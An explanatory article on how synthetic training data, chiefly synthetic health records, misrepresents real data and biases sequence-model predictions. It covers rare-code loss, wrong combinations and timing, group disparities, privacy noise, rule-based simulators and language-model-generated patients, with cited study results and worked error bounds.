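# How synthetic training data that misrepresents real data biases the predictions of sequence models

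## What does it mean for synthetic sequences to misrepresent real data?

Synthetic data are records that a program or model, called the *generator*, produces to stand in for real records, called the *source data*. For example, a health authority that cannot share its million patient histories with outsiders can fit a model to them, use it to generate a million invented histories, and share those instead. Perkonoja, Auranen and Virta (2023), in *Methods for generating and evaluating synthetic longitudinal patient data*, credit the idea to a 1993 proposal by the statistician Donald Rubin. According to *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*, national platforms such as NHS England and France's Health Data Hub are exploring synthetic data, mainly for testing software, training AI models and sharing data.

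Many models trained on such records are *sequence models*, which process events in order and predict a later event or an outcome. The events may be diagnoses, words, sensor readings or the letters of a genome. The usual designs are recurrent networks, which process one event at a time and update a running summary, and transformers, which use all the earlier events at each step. If the synthetic records contain too few strokes, or a drug that regularly appears before the diagnosis it treats, the model learns that error.

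### Why train on invented records

Privacy is the most common reason for generating synthetic health records. Loni, Poursalim and colleagues (2025), in *A review on generative AI models for synthetic medical text*, surveyed 52 studies of such records. Of the 17 that generated longitudinal records, which follow one patient over several visits, 16 aimed to protect patients' privacy. Of the 22 that generated continuous signals such as heart traces, 12 aimed instead to make up for a shortage of data.

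Sometimes there are few patients to learn from. Yang et al. (2026), in *InterGenEHR+*, generated trajectories for people on mechanical ventilation and venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Rare outcomes cause a related problem even in large datasets. If one record in a thousand contains a stroke, a model can be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one, and ordinary models do tend towards this, according to *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*.

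In *Synthesize High-dimensional Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Hierarchical Autoregressive Language Model*, Theodorou, Xiao and Sun (2023) used synthetic records to correct a class imbalance. A classifier trained on 50,000 patients without a cancer label and 1,000 with one was 49.7% accurate, no better than chance. Adding 49,000 cancer patients generated by their model, HALO, raised accuracy to 93.1%. Balancing the data with real cancer patients instead raised it to 95.1%, so the synthetic patients provided nearly all of the gain that real ones did.

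### What a record looks like

Here is an invented patient, a woman born in 1956, as a sequence model might receive her:

| Date | Recorded diagnoses |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2009 | Hypertension |
| 4 June 2013 | Type 2 diabetes, obesity |
| 18 June 2013 | High cholesterol |
| 9 November 2016 | Diabetic retinopathy (eye damage) |
| 21 February 2019 | Chronic kidney disease |

Suppose a model must predict, on 18 June 2013, whether she will develop chronic kidney disease within ten years. Her *history*, h, is the model's input about her up to that point: three visits, four diagnoses and the gaps between the visits. The outcome, or label, y is 1 because she develops the disease in 2019.

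The time between visits carries information too. *SynEHR* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grouped hospital visits with the same cancer diagnosis by the time since the previous visit. Visits within a week were associated with acute-care drugs, visits after 8 to 90 days with chemotherapy-related drugs, and visits after a longer interval with surveillance and long-term medication. Some generators are trained without this timing. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes "flattened" formats that reduce a patient to one list of codes, which preserves how common each diagnosis is but discards the order of diagnoses and the time between visits.

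### Kinds of generator

The oldest generators run on hand-written rules. A programmer sets probabilities, such as the chance that a person of a given age develops diabetes or that a person with diabetes then develops retinopathy, and the program uses them to sample events at random. People can trace and audit explicit rules, and *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (Baggio, 2026) contrasts this advantage with the opacity of generators that learn from data.

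Miletic and Sariyar (2025) reviewed 115 studies in *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* and found that generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders and diffusion models dominate. A GAN consists of two neural networks. One turns random numbers into records, the other classifies records as real or synthetic, and training pushes the first to produce records that the second misclassifies. A variational autoencoder compresses each real record into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the record from that list. It generates new records by feeding random numbers into the rebuilding half. Diffusion models add noise to real records in small steps, learn to undo those steps, and generate new records by running the reversal from pure noise.

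Autoregressive models, which are increasingly common, generate patient records one event or visit at a time. Like language models, they draw each one from probabilities that depend on everything generated so far. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) note in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* that the method suits patient histories because these are ordered and vary in length. Its weakness is *error accumulation*, in which small errors can grow along the record because each step depends on the generator's own earlier output.

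The families overlap, since the variational autoencoder in *EVA* (2020) also generates visits step by step. A model can also be both a generator and a predictor. According to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), Delphi-2M, a transformer trained on data from 0.4 million participants in the UK Biobank health study, predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past and can also generate synthetic health histories up to 20 years long.

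### Four things that can be wrong

Probability theory allows anyone to break a sequence into steps, whatever produced it. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the visits in a history, where each x holds the codes of that visit and the gap since the one before, and y for the outcome. Then

p(x₁, …, xₙ, y) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) × p(y | x₁, …, xₙ)

Each factor is the probability of the next item given everything earlier. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any data distribution. Let p_r be the distribution of the real records and p_s that of the synthetic ones. A perfect generator would match every factor, so p_s would equal p_r. An imperfect one can fail in four ways.

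Synthetic sequences can include an event too often or too rarely. The *prevalence* of a condition or label is the share of cases that have it. For example, a generator may generate retinopathy in 2% of its synthetic patients when 4% of real patients have it.

Synthetic sequences can match the frequency of each event in the real data but combine events at the wrong rates. Suppose 10% of real patients have diabetes and 4% have retinopathy, and every patient with retinopathy also has diabetes. A generator that draws the two diagnoses independently at these rates gives both to only 0.4% of its patients, a tenth of the true share.

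A synthetic sequence can contain the right events in the wrong order or at the wrong intervals. The woman's retinopathy might come before her diabetes, or the two weeks between her visits in June 2013 might become two years.

*Relation to the outcome.* The final factor, p(y | h), can be wrong even when every history is realistic. If 30 in 100 real patients with her history develop kidney disease but only 15 in 100 synthetic ones do, checking the histories alone will not reveal the error, and a model trained on the synthetic data will learn the wrong risk.

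A generator that gets the combinations of codes right must also get the frequencies of single codes right, but it can match the frequencies and still get the combinations wrong. To measure how much this matters, Theodorou and colleagues compared real and synthetic outpatient records on the probabilities of single codes, of pairs of codes in the same visit, and of pairs across consecutive visits, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. They also trained classifiers for 11 chronic diseases on each generator's output and tested them on real patients, half of whom had the disease, so guessing scores 0.5.

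| Generator | Single codes (R²) | Pairs within a visit (R²) | Pairs across visits (R²) | Classifier accuracy on real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA (variational autoencoder) | 0.910 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.508 |
| SynTEG (GAN) | 0.915 | 0.082 | 0.355 | 0.507 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.900 | 0.127 | 0.077 | 0.506 |
| GPT (small transformer) | 0.743 | 0.262 | 0.382 | 0.851 |
| HALO – Coarse (HALO without its within-visit part) | 0.794 | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.867 |
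| HALO | 0.914 | 0.362 | 0.508 | 0.879 |
| Real records | – | – | – | 0.891 |

GPT had the worst single-code score but produced an adequate classifier, while three generators with excellent single-code scores produced classifiers that performed no better than chance. SynTEG and HALO – Coarse score about the same on pairs of codes across visits, yet their classifiers are 36 points apart. The most likely explanation is that the generators differ in how well they reproduce the relation between history and label, which none of the three R² columns measures. Theodorou and colleagues built HALO and adapted some of the competing generators for the test, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the mismatch between R² scores and classifier performance does not depend on the ranking.

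Synthetic sequences can also preserve other features of the real data while misrepresenting timing. In *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) ran one generator repeatedly on the same Andalusian records. The run that best preserved the associations between variables was the furthest from the real curves of diagnoses by age, at a distance of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for the closest run.

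The same division applies in other fields. *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health* lists the risks that synthetic genomes will have the wrong frequencies of rare variants, the wrong linkage between variants that people tend to inherit together, or the wrong relation between genes and traits.

### Distortion, artefacts and shortcuts

*Distortion* is any difference between p_s and p_r that is not due to chance. Two random samples of a thousand patients will differ a little, but that difference shrinks as the samples grow, while distortion remains however many records the generator produces. The *density ratio*, p_r divided by p_s, measures the distortion for a single record. A history that makes up 2 in 1,000 real records and 1 in 1,000 synthetic ones has a ratio of 2, so it appears in the synthetic data half as often as it should.

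An *artefact* is a regularity that comes from the generator rather than the world, such as a code that ends every synthetic visit. Artefacts matter most when real and synthetic records are mixed in one training set. A record's *provenance* is whether it is real or synthetic. In the cancer experiment above, provenance nearly determined the label, because 49,000 of the 50,000 cancer patients were synthetic and all the other patients were real. A model could in principle have learned to spot HALO's artefacts instead of cancer. The artefacts would then have been a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use. The 93.1% accuracy suggests that the model mostly did not rely on them.

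### Biased predictions

*Biased predictions* are consistently too high or too low on real cases, either overall or for a group. The bias for a group is the average predicted risk minus the share of its members who develop the outcome. This is bias in the statistical sense. *Bias (statistical)*, an entry in NIST's forensic science lexicon, distinguishes it from random error and notes that it can occur without prejudice.

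For patients whose true risk is 20%, a model that predicts 12% for all of them is biased. Random errors, such as predicting 12% for one patient and 28% for the next, cancel over many patients. If the bias comes from the generator that produced the synthetic training data, retraining the model on a new batch from the same generator will not remove it.

Some unfairness is already in the real data. Baggio imagines a dataset in which people from deprived areas make up 0.5% of participants but 15% of the population being studied. Real records can also preserve unequal treatment. If hospitals admitted Black patients to intensive care later than white patients, a model may learn a higher threshold for treating Black patients. A flawless generator would reproduce this unfairness without any distortion in the sense used here, since p_s would equal p_r. Baggio argues that generators may also amplify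 the unfairness, which is plausible, but the argument is based on how such systems learn, not on a measurement.

Distortion introduced by the generator is a separate fault, and Ortuño and colleagues measured a case of it. Their source data were Andalusian records covering 908,673 people with diabetes. In all but two runs, the generator produced a synthetic population with a larger share of women than the records had.

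### Scoring the predictions

The most common score is the *AUROC*, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk should develop the disease. If a well-calibrated model's predicted risks were all halved, they would be far too low, but the AUROC would not change because the ranking would stay the same. A good AUROC is therefore only weak evidence that a model's predictions are unbiased.

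Models can perform poorly even when no synthetic data is involved. *Literature‐informed ensemble machine learning for three‐year diabetic kidney disease risk prediction* reports that most existing models for the disease reach an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.75 and often have limited calibration. A fair judgement of synthetic data therefore needs a baseline model that is trained and tested on real records (*TRTR*, train on real, test on real). This baseline is compared with a model trained on synthetic data and tested on real data (*TSTR*), a method that Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) proposed for evaluating GANs in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. In one of their tests, a GAN generated images of handwritten digits as sequences. A classifier trained on the synthetic digits identified 97.5% of real digits correctly, 1.6 percentage points below the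 99.1% achieved by one trained on real digits.

*TSTS* (train on synthetic, test on synthetic) uses no real cases. If a generator links kidney disease too strongly to retinopathy, the link is exaggerated in both the training and test patients, so a model that learns it scores well. Testing on real patients instead (TSTR) exposes that error. It does not reveal unfairness in the source data, because the real test records usually come from the same database and have the same gaps.

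## How do generators get the frequency and combination of events wrong?

### Why rare conditions suffer first

A source set of 10,000 patients gives a generator about 10 examples of a condition that affects 1 in 1,000. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, so by chance one source set may contain 7 patients with the condition and another 13. A condition that affects 1 in 10 patients gives about 1,000 examples, plus or minus 30. The typical error is therefore about 30% for the rare condition and 3% for the common one.

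Combinations of events are even harder to reproduce. Suppose 5% of patients with the rare condition also have kidney failure. A source set of 10,000 patients then contains an average of 0.5 patients with both, and 61% of such sets contain none. A set with none gives a generator no evidence that the combination exists. The same problem affects small groups of people. In a minority that makes up 2% of the patients, the expected number with the rare condition is 0.2.

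These errors start as chance variation, because a different sample of real patients would have different ones. Once a generator learns them, they become distortion, because every batch of synthetic records repeats them.

### How fitting drops rare codes

Autoregressive generators learn by making the source records as probable as possible. In the notation used above, training lowers the average loss

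L = −Σ p_r(x) log p_s(x)

where the sum runs over all possible records x. Each record counts in proportion to its real frequency. If a generator gives a pattern half its true probability and spreads the rest over everything else, the average loss rises by about 0.02 when the pattern makes up 10% of records, but by only about 0.0002 when it makes up 0.1%. Training gains a hundred times less from correcting the rare pattern, so a model with limited size or training time mostly improves on the common ones. According to *AdaPCLA* (2026), rare codes also give sparse and unstable signals about which other codes accompany them, and a generator can become more realistic on average while still underrepresenting them.

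Additional rare codes can disappear when the trained model generates records. Many programs use nucleus sampling, which at each step chooses only from the most likely options, up to a set total probability such as 95%. This excludes most rare codes.

Jiang and colleagues measured the loss for five generators fitted to MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care patients. The real data contained 45,517 patients and 6,955 different diagnosis codes. Each generator produced about 10,000 synthetic patients.

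| Generator | Different codes produced | Share of real codes | Fit to real code frequencies (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 3,849 | 55% | 0.955 |
| MedGAN | 2,429 | 35% | 0.979 |
| GPT baseline | 2,244 | 32% | 0.873 |
| PromptEHR | 1,772 | 25% | 0.866 |
| CorGAN | 1,467 | 21% | 0.624 |

Some of this loss comes from sample size. A code found in only one of the 45,517 real patients would appear in a perfect sample of 10,000 about a fifth of the time. But all five generators produced samples of about the same size, so this cannot explain why one covers 55% of the codes and another 21%.

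MedGAN has the best R² even though it never produced two thirds of the codes. R² depends almost entirely on the common codes, so leaving out a code with a true frequency near zero barely lowers it. When Jiang and colleagues sorted the codes into ten groups by frequency, every generator fitted the most common tenth well and the rarest tenths badly.

Generation settings probably explain part of the ranking. HALO makes a separate random draw for each code and has no cut-off, while the GPT baseline considered only the 50 most likely codes at each step. For PromptEHR, Jiang and colleagues added twice the logarithm of each code's real frequency to its score to bring the output closer to real frequencies. This multiplies each code's probability by the square of its frequency, so a code that is 10 times rarer than another becomes a further 100 times less likely relative to it. They also switched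 off a training step that swaps codes at random, because it made codes with fewer than 10 occurrences up to 4,700 times too common.

Generators get combinations wrong even among the codes they do reproduce. Real visits contained 11.0 codes on average, while visits generated by HALO, PromptEHR and the GPT baseline averaged 8.2 to 9.3. Some real visits had more than 30 codes, but the generated visits mostly had fewer than 15. Patients with many illnesses at once are therefore too rare in the synthetic data.

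Researchers often avoid the problem by cutting each code to its first three digits, which reduces the 6,955 codes to 1,071. Code 250 then covers both well-controlled type 2 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency. Shortening the codes makes the scores look better, but the synthetic data no longer shows which condition a patient has.

### Too little source data

Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, looked for the number of records below which neural generators are not worth using. Shrivastava preregistered the hypothesis, main measure and analysis before the main runs. The benchmark used eight large public datasets, cut down to sizes between 200 and 20,000 rows, and four clinical datasets that were already small. All twelve are tables with a yes-or-no outcome, not sequences.

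Shrivastava compared three neural generators, CTGAN (a GAN), TVAE (a variational autoencoder) and TabDDPM (a diffusion model), with four simple methods. The simplest method draws every column independently, so it gets the frequencies right and the combinations wrong. Another, SMOTE, makes new records by interpolating between similar real ones. Shrivastava scored each method by the TSTR AUROC of three standard classifiers and repeated each test with five random seeds, for 2,220 runs in total.

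In the benchmark, the neural generators did not pull ahead of the simple methods at any sample size. In 23 of the 24 pairings of a neural generator with a large dataset, the neural generator never beat the best simple method by more than the variation between seeds. The exception was TVAE on 500 rows of a diabetes dataset. Shrivastava expected the simple methods to have their biggest advantage when data were scarcest, but the reverse happened. The best simple method beat all three neural generators on 62% of datasets at the three smallest sizes and on every dataset from 2,000 rows upwards.

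When the neural generator CTGAN had only 200 rows of a census income dataset, it learned almost nothing about how the columns relate to the outcome. Classifiers trained on its records reached an AUROC of 0.536, close to the 0.488 from records whose columns were generated independently. Classifiers trained on real records reached 0.855, and those trained on SMOTE's records reached 0.822. With 10,000 rows, CTGAN's records gave 0.878, against 0.909 for real records. CTGAN's settings may explain part of the failure at 200 rows, because the tuning procedure often chose training batches larger than the dataset.

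The win count overstates the advantage of the simple methods. In 81% of comparisons, the gap between the two best methods was smaller than the variation between seeds. The pattern also didn't hold on the small clinical datasets, where TabDDPM was best on one, TVAE on another, and a third ended in a tie. SMOTE also stays so close to real records that it leaks information about them. An attack that guesses whether a person was in the source data reached an AUROC of 0.740 against SMOTE and 0.530 against TVAE, where 0.5 is chance. This leak rules SMOTE out for much of the data sharing that synthetic health records are meant to allow.

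Patient histories have far more possible combinations than a table with a few dozen columns, so generating them probably requires more source data than the generators in the benchmark needed. The benchmark did not test this.

### One model for unequal groups

A small group can get worse synthetic data even when it has plenty of records. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of group size and complexity separately, using artificial data with six yes-or-no attributes, one of which marked a person's group. When they cut one group from half to a tenth of the 40,000 records, every generator they tested reproduced that group less accurately than the other. When they kept the groups the same size but gave one more complicated relationships between attributes, generators too simple to express them did worse on that group, and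 the two effects added up.

They then tested generators on census records of nearly 490,000 Americans, with about ten white people for every Black person. For each group, they compared the real and synthetic frequencies of every pair of attributes. Their error score is 0 when the frequencies match and 100 when they do not overlap at all. The AIM generator, which they ran without privacy noise, had an error of 3.2 for white men and 12.0 for Black men. Across the methods, errors were usually two to four times larger for Black people than for white people.

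When Andrey and colleagues fitted a separate AIM model to each group, using the same records and algorithm, the error for Black men fell from 12.0 to 3.0. Most of the original error therefore came from fitting one model to everyone, because the structure it chose suited the white majority. A shortage of examples does not fully explain the error, since the records included roughly 45,000 Black people. These generators are statistical models of tables, not neural networks, but the same mechanism applies to any generator that learns one set of relationships from pooled data, because fitting the largest group reduces its overall error the most.

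### Noise added for privacy

Some generators add random noise during fitting to meet a standard called differential privacy. It requires that adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

For a single count, the usual method adds noise with a typical size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the typical noise is 10 patients, which changes a count of 1,000 by about 1% but can turn a count of 10 into 0 or 20. Noise can also add patients with combinations of events that no real patient has. If the program resets negative counts to zero and makes no other correction, each of these combinations receives 5 patients on average, so a thousand of them would add about 5,000 patients.

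Noise can therefore make rare events either too common or too rare. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021) tested three private generators and found that some narrowed the gap in size between large and small groups (the "Robin Hood" effect) while others widened it (the "Matthew" effect). In both cases, classification accuracy fell disproportionately for the underrepresented groups. Preserving or even increasing a group's size does not help much if noise has scrambled the relationships within it.

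Noise also reduces the benefit of separate models, because each one is trained on fewer people and the noise affects it more. When Andrey and colleagues set ε to 1, the error for Black men was 8.1 with separate models and 8.6 with a shared one.

### Codes and records that cannot exist

Transformers process and generate data in units called tokens. To limit the number of distinct tokens, some health-record models split a diagnosis code into pieces, so that E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications) becomes "E11" and ".9". Because ".9" follows many beginnings in real records, a model that generates codes piece by piece may also attach it to I10, the code for ordinary high blood pressure. The US coding system has no I10.9, so the synthetic record would contain a code that does not exist.

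Zhou, Catic and colleagues (2026), in *From Statistical Fidelity to Clinical Consistency*, cite an invalid-token rate of 0.02% for Curiosity, a transformer that splits codes this way and is built mainly to forecast patients' health. At that rate, a dataset the size of theirs, with about 150 million tokens from 180,712 patients, would contain some 30,000 invalid codes, or about one for every six patients. Their own generator, Coogee, gives each of 31,901 medical concepts a single token, so it cannot produce a code that is not on the list.

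Invented codes are probably a minor source of distortion, because they are rare and a program can find them all by checking each code against the official list. Impossible combinations of valid codes are harder to catch. Coogee reproduced the frequencies of single codes with an R² of 0.99 and of pairs of codes within a visit with an R² of 0.94, but three clinicians who reviewed 20 of its records found inconsistencies in 45% to 60% of them. Zhou and colleagues describe contradictions such as pregnancy-related procedures for men and drugs prescribed without a plausible reason.

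A generator can have a high R² and still produce many faulty records. Suppose it assigns contradictory codes a total probability of 0.5% at each step. A typical synthetic visit in this dataset had 124 codes, so 46% of such visits would contain at least one contradiction. Each contradictory pair would still be too rare to change the R² much.

The clinicians' figure is uncertain because the sample was small and the reviewers used different criteria. One reviewer checked each record against medical rules and judged all 20 real records plausible, but only 8 of the 20 synthetic ones. The other two judged whether each record was coherent as a whole, and their scores for real and synthetic records did not differ significantly. The first reviewer's result is more informative for model training, because a sequence model learns from the individual codes and not from the overall impression.

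### Rules that describe guideline care

Generators with hand-written rules avoid most of these problems because a programmer can set how often a rare disease occurs. Their errors come from what the rules leave out. Synthea, an open-source generator, moves simulated people through flowcharts for 38 conditions and circumstances. Its developers based the population on census figures, the steps of care on clinical guidelines, and the outcomes on medical literature and expert opinion.

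In *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) tested Synthea using a ready-made population of 1.2 million synthetic Massachusetts residents. They calculated four standard measures of healthcare quality and compared them with published rates for real patients.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for colorectal cancer, ages 50 to 75 | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
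| Death within 30 days of admission for COPD, a chronic lung disease | 0.7% (3 of 409) | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% (0 of 207) | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| High blood pressure brought under control | 0% (0 of 241,311) | 74.5% | 69.7% |

The screening rate was close to the national rate, though the abstract gives 63%, which is further from it. Counting every admission of a patient with COPD raised the death rate to 4.7% or 5.7% (the paper gives both figures), which is still below the real rate. Chance does not explain the absence of complications, because 207 operations at the real rate would produce about six, and the probability of seeing none is 0.2%.

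Synthea had the frequency of high blood pressure about right, at 31% of adults against 33% nationally, but none of its patients got their blood pressure under control after diagnosis. A sequence model trained on these records would learn that treatment never works. Synthea also had too many obese adults, 62.6% compared with 23.3% in Massachusetts. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because its simulated people gain weight but never lose it.

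Guidelines describe what should happen, so a program that follows them leaves out missed appointments, wrong drugs and the harm that results. Of the eight complications that the hip and knee measure counts, Synthea had a code only for pneumonia.

In an earlier check described in *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data*, Synthea's developers compared its patients with public statistics on type 2 diabetes and found other errors, in age at diagnosis, prevalence by race, rates of accompanying illness and survival. All these results describe early versions of the program, and later ones may do better. Users can also adapt the rules. *Synthetic data within a common data model for artificial intelligence applications* describes a Colombian project that added a module to produce only pregnant patients and set each region's population from the 2018 census. Census figures can correct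 who the patients are, but they do not show how often care goes wrong.

### Language models that invent patients

A general-purpose language model can write a patient record from a one-line prompt, without source data from a hospital. It bases the patient on textbooks, case reports, web pages and other training text about the disease. Such text tends to describe a typical patient and does not sample the population.

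In a 2025 experiment, researchers tested seven open-weight models with ten standard prompts for each of 20 diseases. Each model generated 100 patient records per prompt, for 140,000 in all. The researchers compared the patients' sex and race with US figures for each disease. The table gives the share of men for four of the models, whose names include their size in billions of parameters.

| Disease | Real share of men | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-14B | Llama 2 13B | Yi-34B |
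|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 10.7% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 24.2% | 16.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 21.5% |
| Major depression | 36.7% | 24.0% | 0.6% | 8.1% | 53.0% |
| Huntington disease | 50.0% | 62.1% | 75.1% | 91.1% | 78.1% |
| High blood pressure | 52.2% | 46.8% | 97.3% | 95.7% | 93.8% |

The larger models mostly exaggerated majorities until nearly every record matched them. Women are 47.8% of real patients with high blood pressure but 1.7% of those Qwen-14B generated, a real-to-synthetic density ratio of 28. This is probably because the model writes each record separately. To match the population, it would have to choose "male" 52% of the time, but a model that favours the most likely answer chooses it nearly every time. This does not explain the excess of men among generated patients with Huntington disease, which affects men and women equally, so the models may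 also default to men when neither sex is more typical.

The racial mix was less predictable. Black patients are 14.7% of real patients with high blood pressure, but they were 77.2% of those generated by Yi-34B and 1.1% of those generated by the smaller Yi-6B. The models underrepresented Hispanic patients by 11.9 percentage points on average.

The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that larger models are more biased. The trend for sex was not statistically significant, and the smallest model left out the patient's sex in 9% to 15% of the records for each disease in the table, which lowers its shares of both men and women. The larger models wrote more complete records (97% of Yi-34B's had all the required details, compared with 63% of Qwen-1.8B's), but completeness doesn't show that the patients are representative. All seven models are several generations old, so the percentages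 may not hold for current ones.

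## How do generators get order and timing wrong?

A generator can match how often each value occurs in the source data and still produce histories that change too often, too rarely or in the wrong order. Suppose a patient is either stable or unstable each day. Real patients stay in the same state the next day with probability 0.9, and synthetic patients with probability 0.8. These probabilities are the same for both states, so real and synthetic patients both spend half their days in each state on average.

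| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days spent unstable | 50% | 50% |
| Average length of an episode | 10 days | 5 days |
| Chance of no change over three days | 73% | 51% |

If s is the probability that a patient stays in the same state from one day to the next, the average stay in that state lasts 1 / (1 − s) days, and the chance of no change over three days is s³. Each state is as common in the synthetic records as in the real ones, so comparing only those frequencies shows no difference. But a sequence model trained on the synthetic records learns that an unstable patient has a 20% chance of being stable tomorrow, twice the real chance.

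### Flattening a history

The simplest cause of such errors is a training format that leaves out time. *CEHR-GPT* (Pang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters by training similar transformers on four ways of writing a patient's history as a sequence. The training data covered about 2.3 million of the 3.7 million patients in a New York hospital system.

The CEHR-GPT format starts with the year of the first visit and the patient's age, sex and race. Each visit is a block that opens with the type of visit and, for hospital stays, ends with where the patient went on discharge. A token between visits gives the number of days that passed, so a 14-day gap is one token. All gaps of more than 1,080 days share one token. A second set of day tokens marks time passing within a hospital stay. After generation, a program rebuilds the dates by reading the tokens in order and counting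 the days forward.

For the invented woman with diabetes, the format would record the two weeks between her visits in June 2013 exactly. But her retinopathy diagnosis came 1,240 days later, so that gap would get the shared token. A program that reads the token as 1,080 days would place the diagnosis 160 days too early.

Pang and colleagues calculated the average number of days lost per gap when a program reads each token as the shortest gap it can stand for. They also measured the share of heart failure patients in each synthetic dataset who went back into hospital within 30 days, which was 25.7% in the real data.

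| Format | Time between visits | Time within hospital stays | Days lost per gap | Heart failure readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEHR-GPT | Days, with one token above 1,080 | Days | 7.7 | 27.6% |
| GPT-OUTPAT | Same as CEHR-GPT | None | 8.0 | 100% |
| CEHR-BERT | Days, then weeks, then months, with one token from 360 days | None | 31.5 | 100% |
| GPT-Vanilla | None | None | 111.2 | Not measurable |

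GPT-Vanilla lists the codes in order with no time tokens, so it loses all the time between events. GPT-OUTPAT loses almost the same amount of time as CEHR-GPT on average, yet all the heart failure patients in its data return within 30 days. Its hospital stays have no length, so admission and discharge fall on the same date, which makes the 30-day count wrong. The average doesn't show this error because most of the gaps it covers are between visits.

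The three formats that lost more time matched the frequencies of single codes better than CEHR-GPT did. Frequency checks would therefore have favoured the datasets with the worst timelines.

Timing did not explain every result. For predictions over a year or two, GPT-OUTPAT came close to the real rates of hospitalisation and stroke. The real share of coronary patients who had bypass surgery was 7.1%, and CEHR-BERT's 5.4% was closer to it than CEHR-GPT's 4.1%. CEHR-GPT stores only the year of the first visit, so every synthetic history starts on 1 January, which shifts the dates of seasonal illnesses. Its smallest unit of time is a day, which is too coarse for intensive care.

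Other datasets keep the order of visits but little of the timing. *Engineering novel features for diabetes complication prediction using synthetic electronic health records* describes 999,936 synthetic patients whose visits are dated only by an age band, usually ten years wide. Two visits in the same band could be a week apart or nine years apart.

### Learning from true pasts, generating from its own

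Autoregressive generators accumulate errors even when their format records time perfectly, because they train on real histories but generate from their own output. *Time-series Generation by Contrastive Imitation* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2023) explains that once a generator produces a history unlike any real one, its training gives little guidance on what should follow, and that later steps that are plausible in themselves cannot make the sequence realistic again. If the generator gives the invented woman a kidney transplant in 2009, ten years before her kidney disease, it must continue from a history that no training example resembles.

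How far this can go depends on the size of the error at each step. *Total variation* is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In the two-state example, it is 0.1 at each step because the chance of staying in the same state is 0.9 in one dataset and 0.8 in the other.

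As *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) explains, total variation is also the lowest probability that an outcome drawn from P differs from one drawn from Q, over all ways of coordinating the two draws.

This gives a bound on error accumulation. Draw a real and a synthetic history side by side in this way, and suppose that the total variation at each step is at most e, whatever the history so far. As long as the two histories have agreed, the next events agree with probability at least 1 − e. The histories therefore agree at all T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T, so

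TV(real sequences, synthetic sequences) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *ROTE* (2026) uses the same product to explain why a model that predicts single steps accurately can rarely reproduce a long sequence without a mistake.

A simpler bound on the total error is T × e, the number of steps times the error per step. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves it by replacing exact steps with approximate ones, one at a time, and adding up the changes. With 100 steps and an error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. Its advantage is that e can be an average over the real histories that the generator sees in training.

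### Why 63% is a worst case

Synthetic sequences reach the 63% bound if every error is an event that never happens to real patients. A generator with a 1% chance of inserting an impossible code at each step will put at least one into about 63% of 100-step histories. Errors that only shift the probabilities of ordinary events distort whole sequences much less. The total variation distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time is 1% for a single toss, but only about 8% for a sequence of 100 tosses.

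The two-state patient falls in between. Over ten steps the bound is 65%, while the true total variation is 36%.

Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proved that when the steps of a sequence are independent, like coin tosses, the error at each step does not determine the error of the whole sequence. In the worst case, the upper and lower limits that the step errors place on the sequence error differ by a factor that grows with the square root of the sequence length T, which is about 10 for 100 steps.

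Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(p_r / p_s) over real records, and autoregressive training lowers it directly. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that, unlike total variation, the KL divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of its expected values at each step. But KL becomes infinite if the generator can never produce something that occurs in the real data, which is common when nucleus sampling cuts off rare codes. Price and colleagues also show how to estimate the total variation between two language models from the probabilities that each model assigns to generated text. Their method doesn't carry over to patient records, because nobody knows the true probability of a real history.

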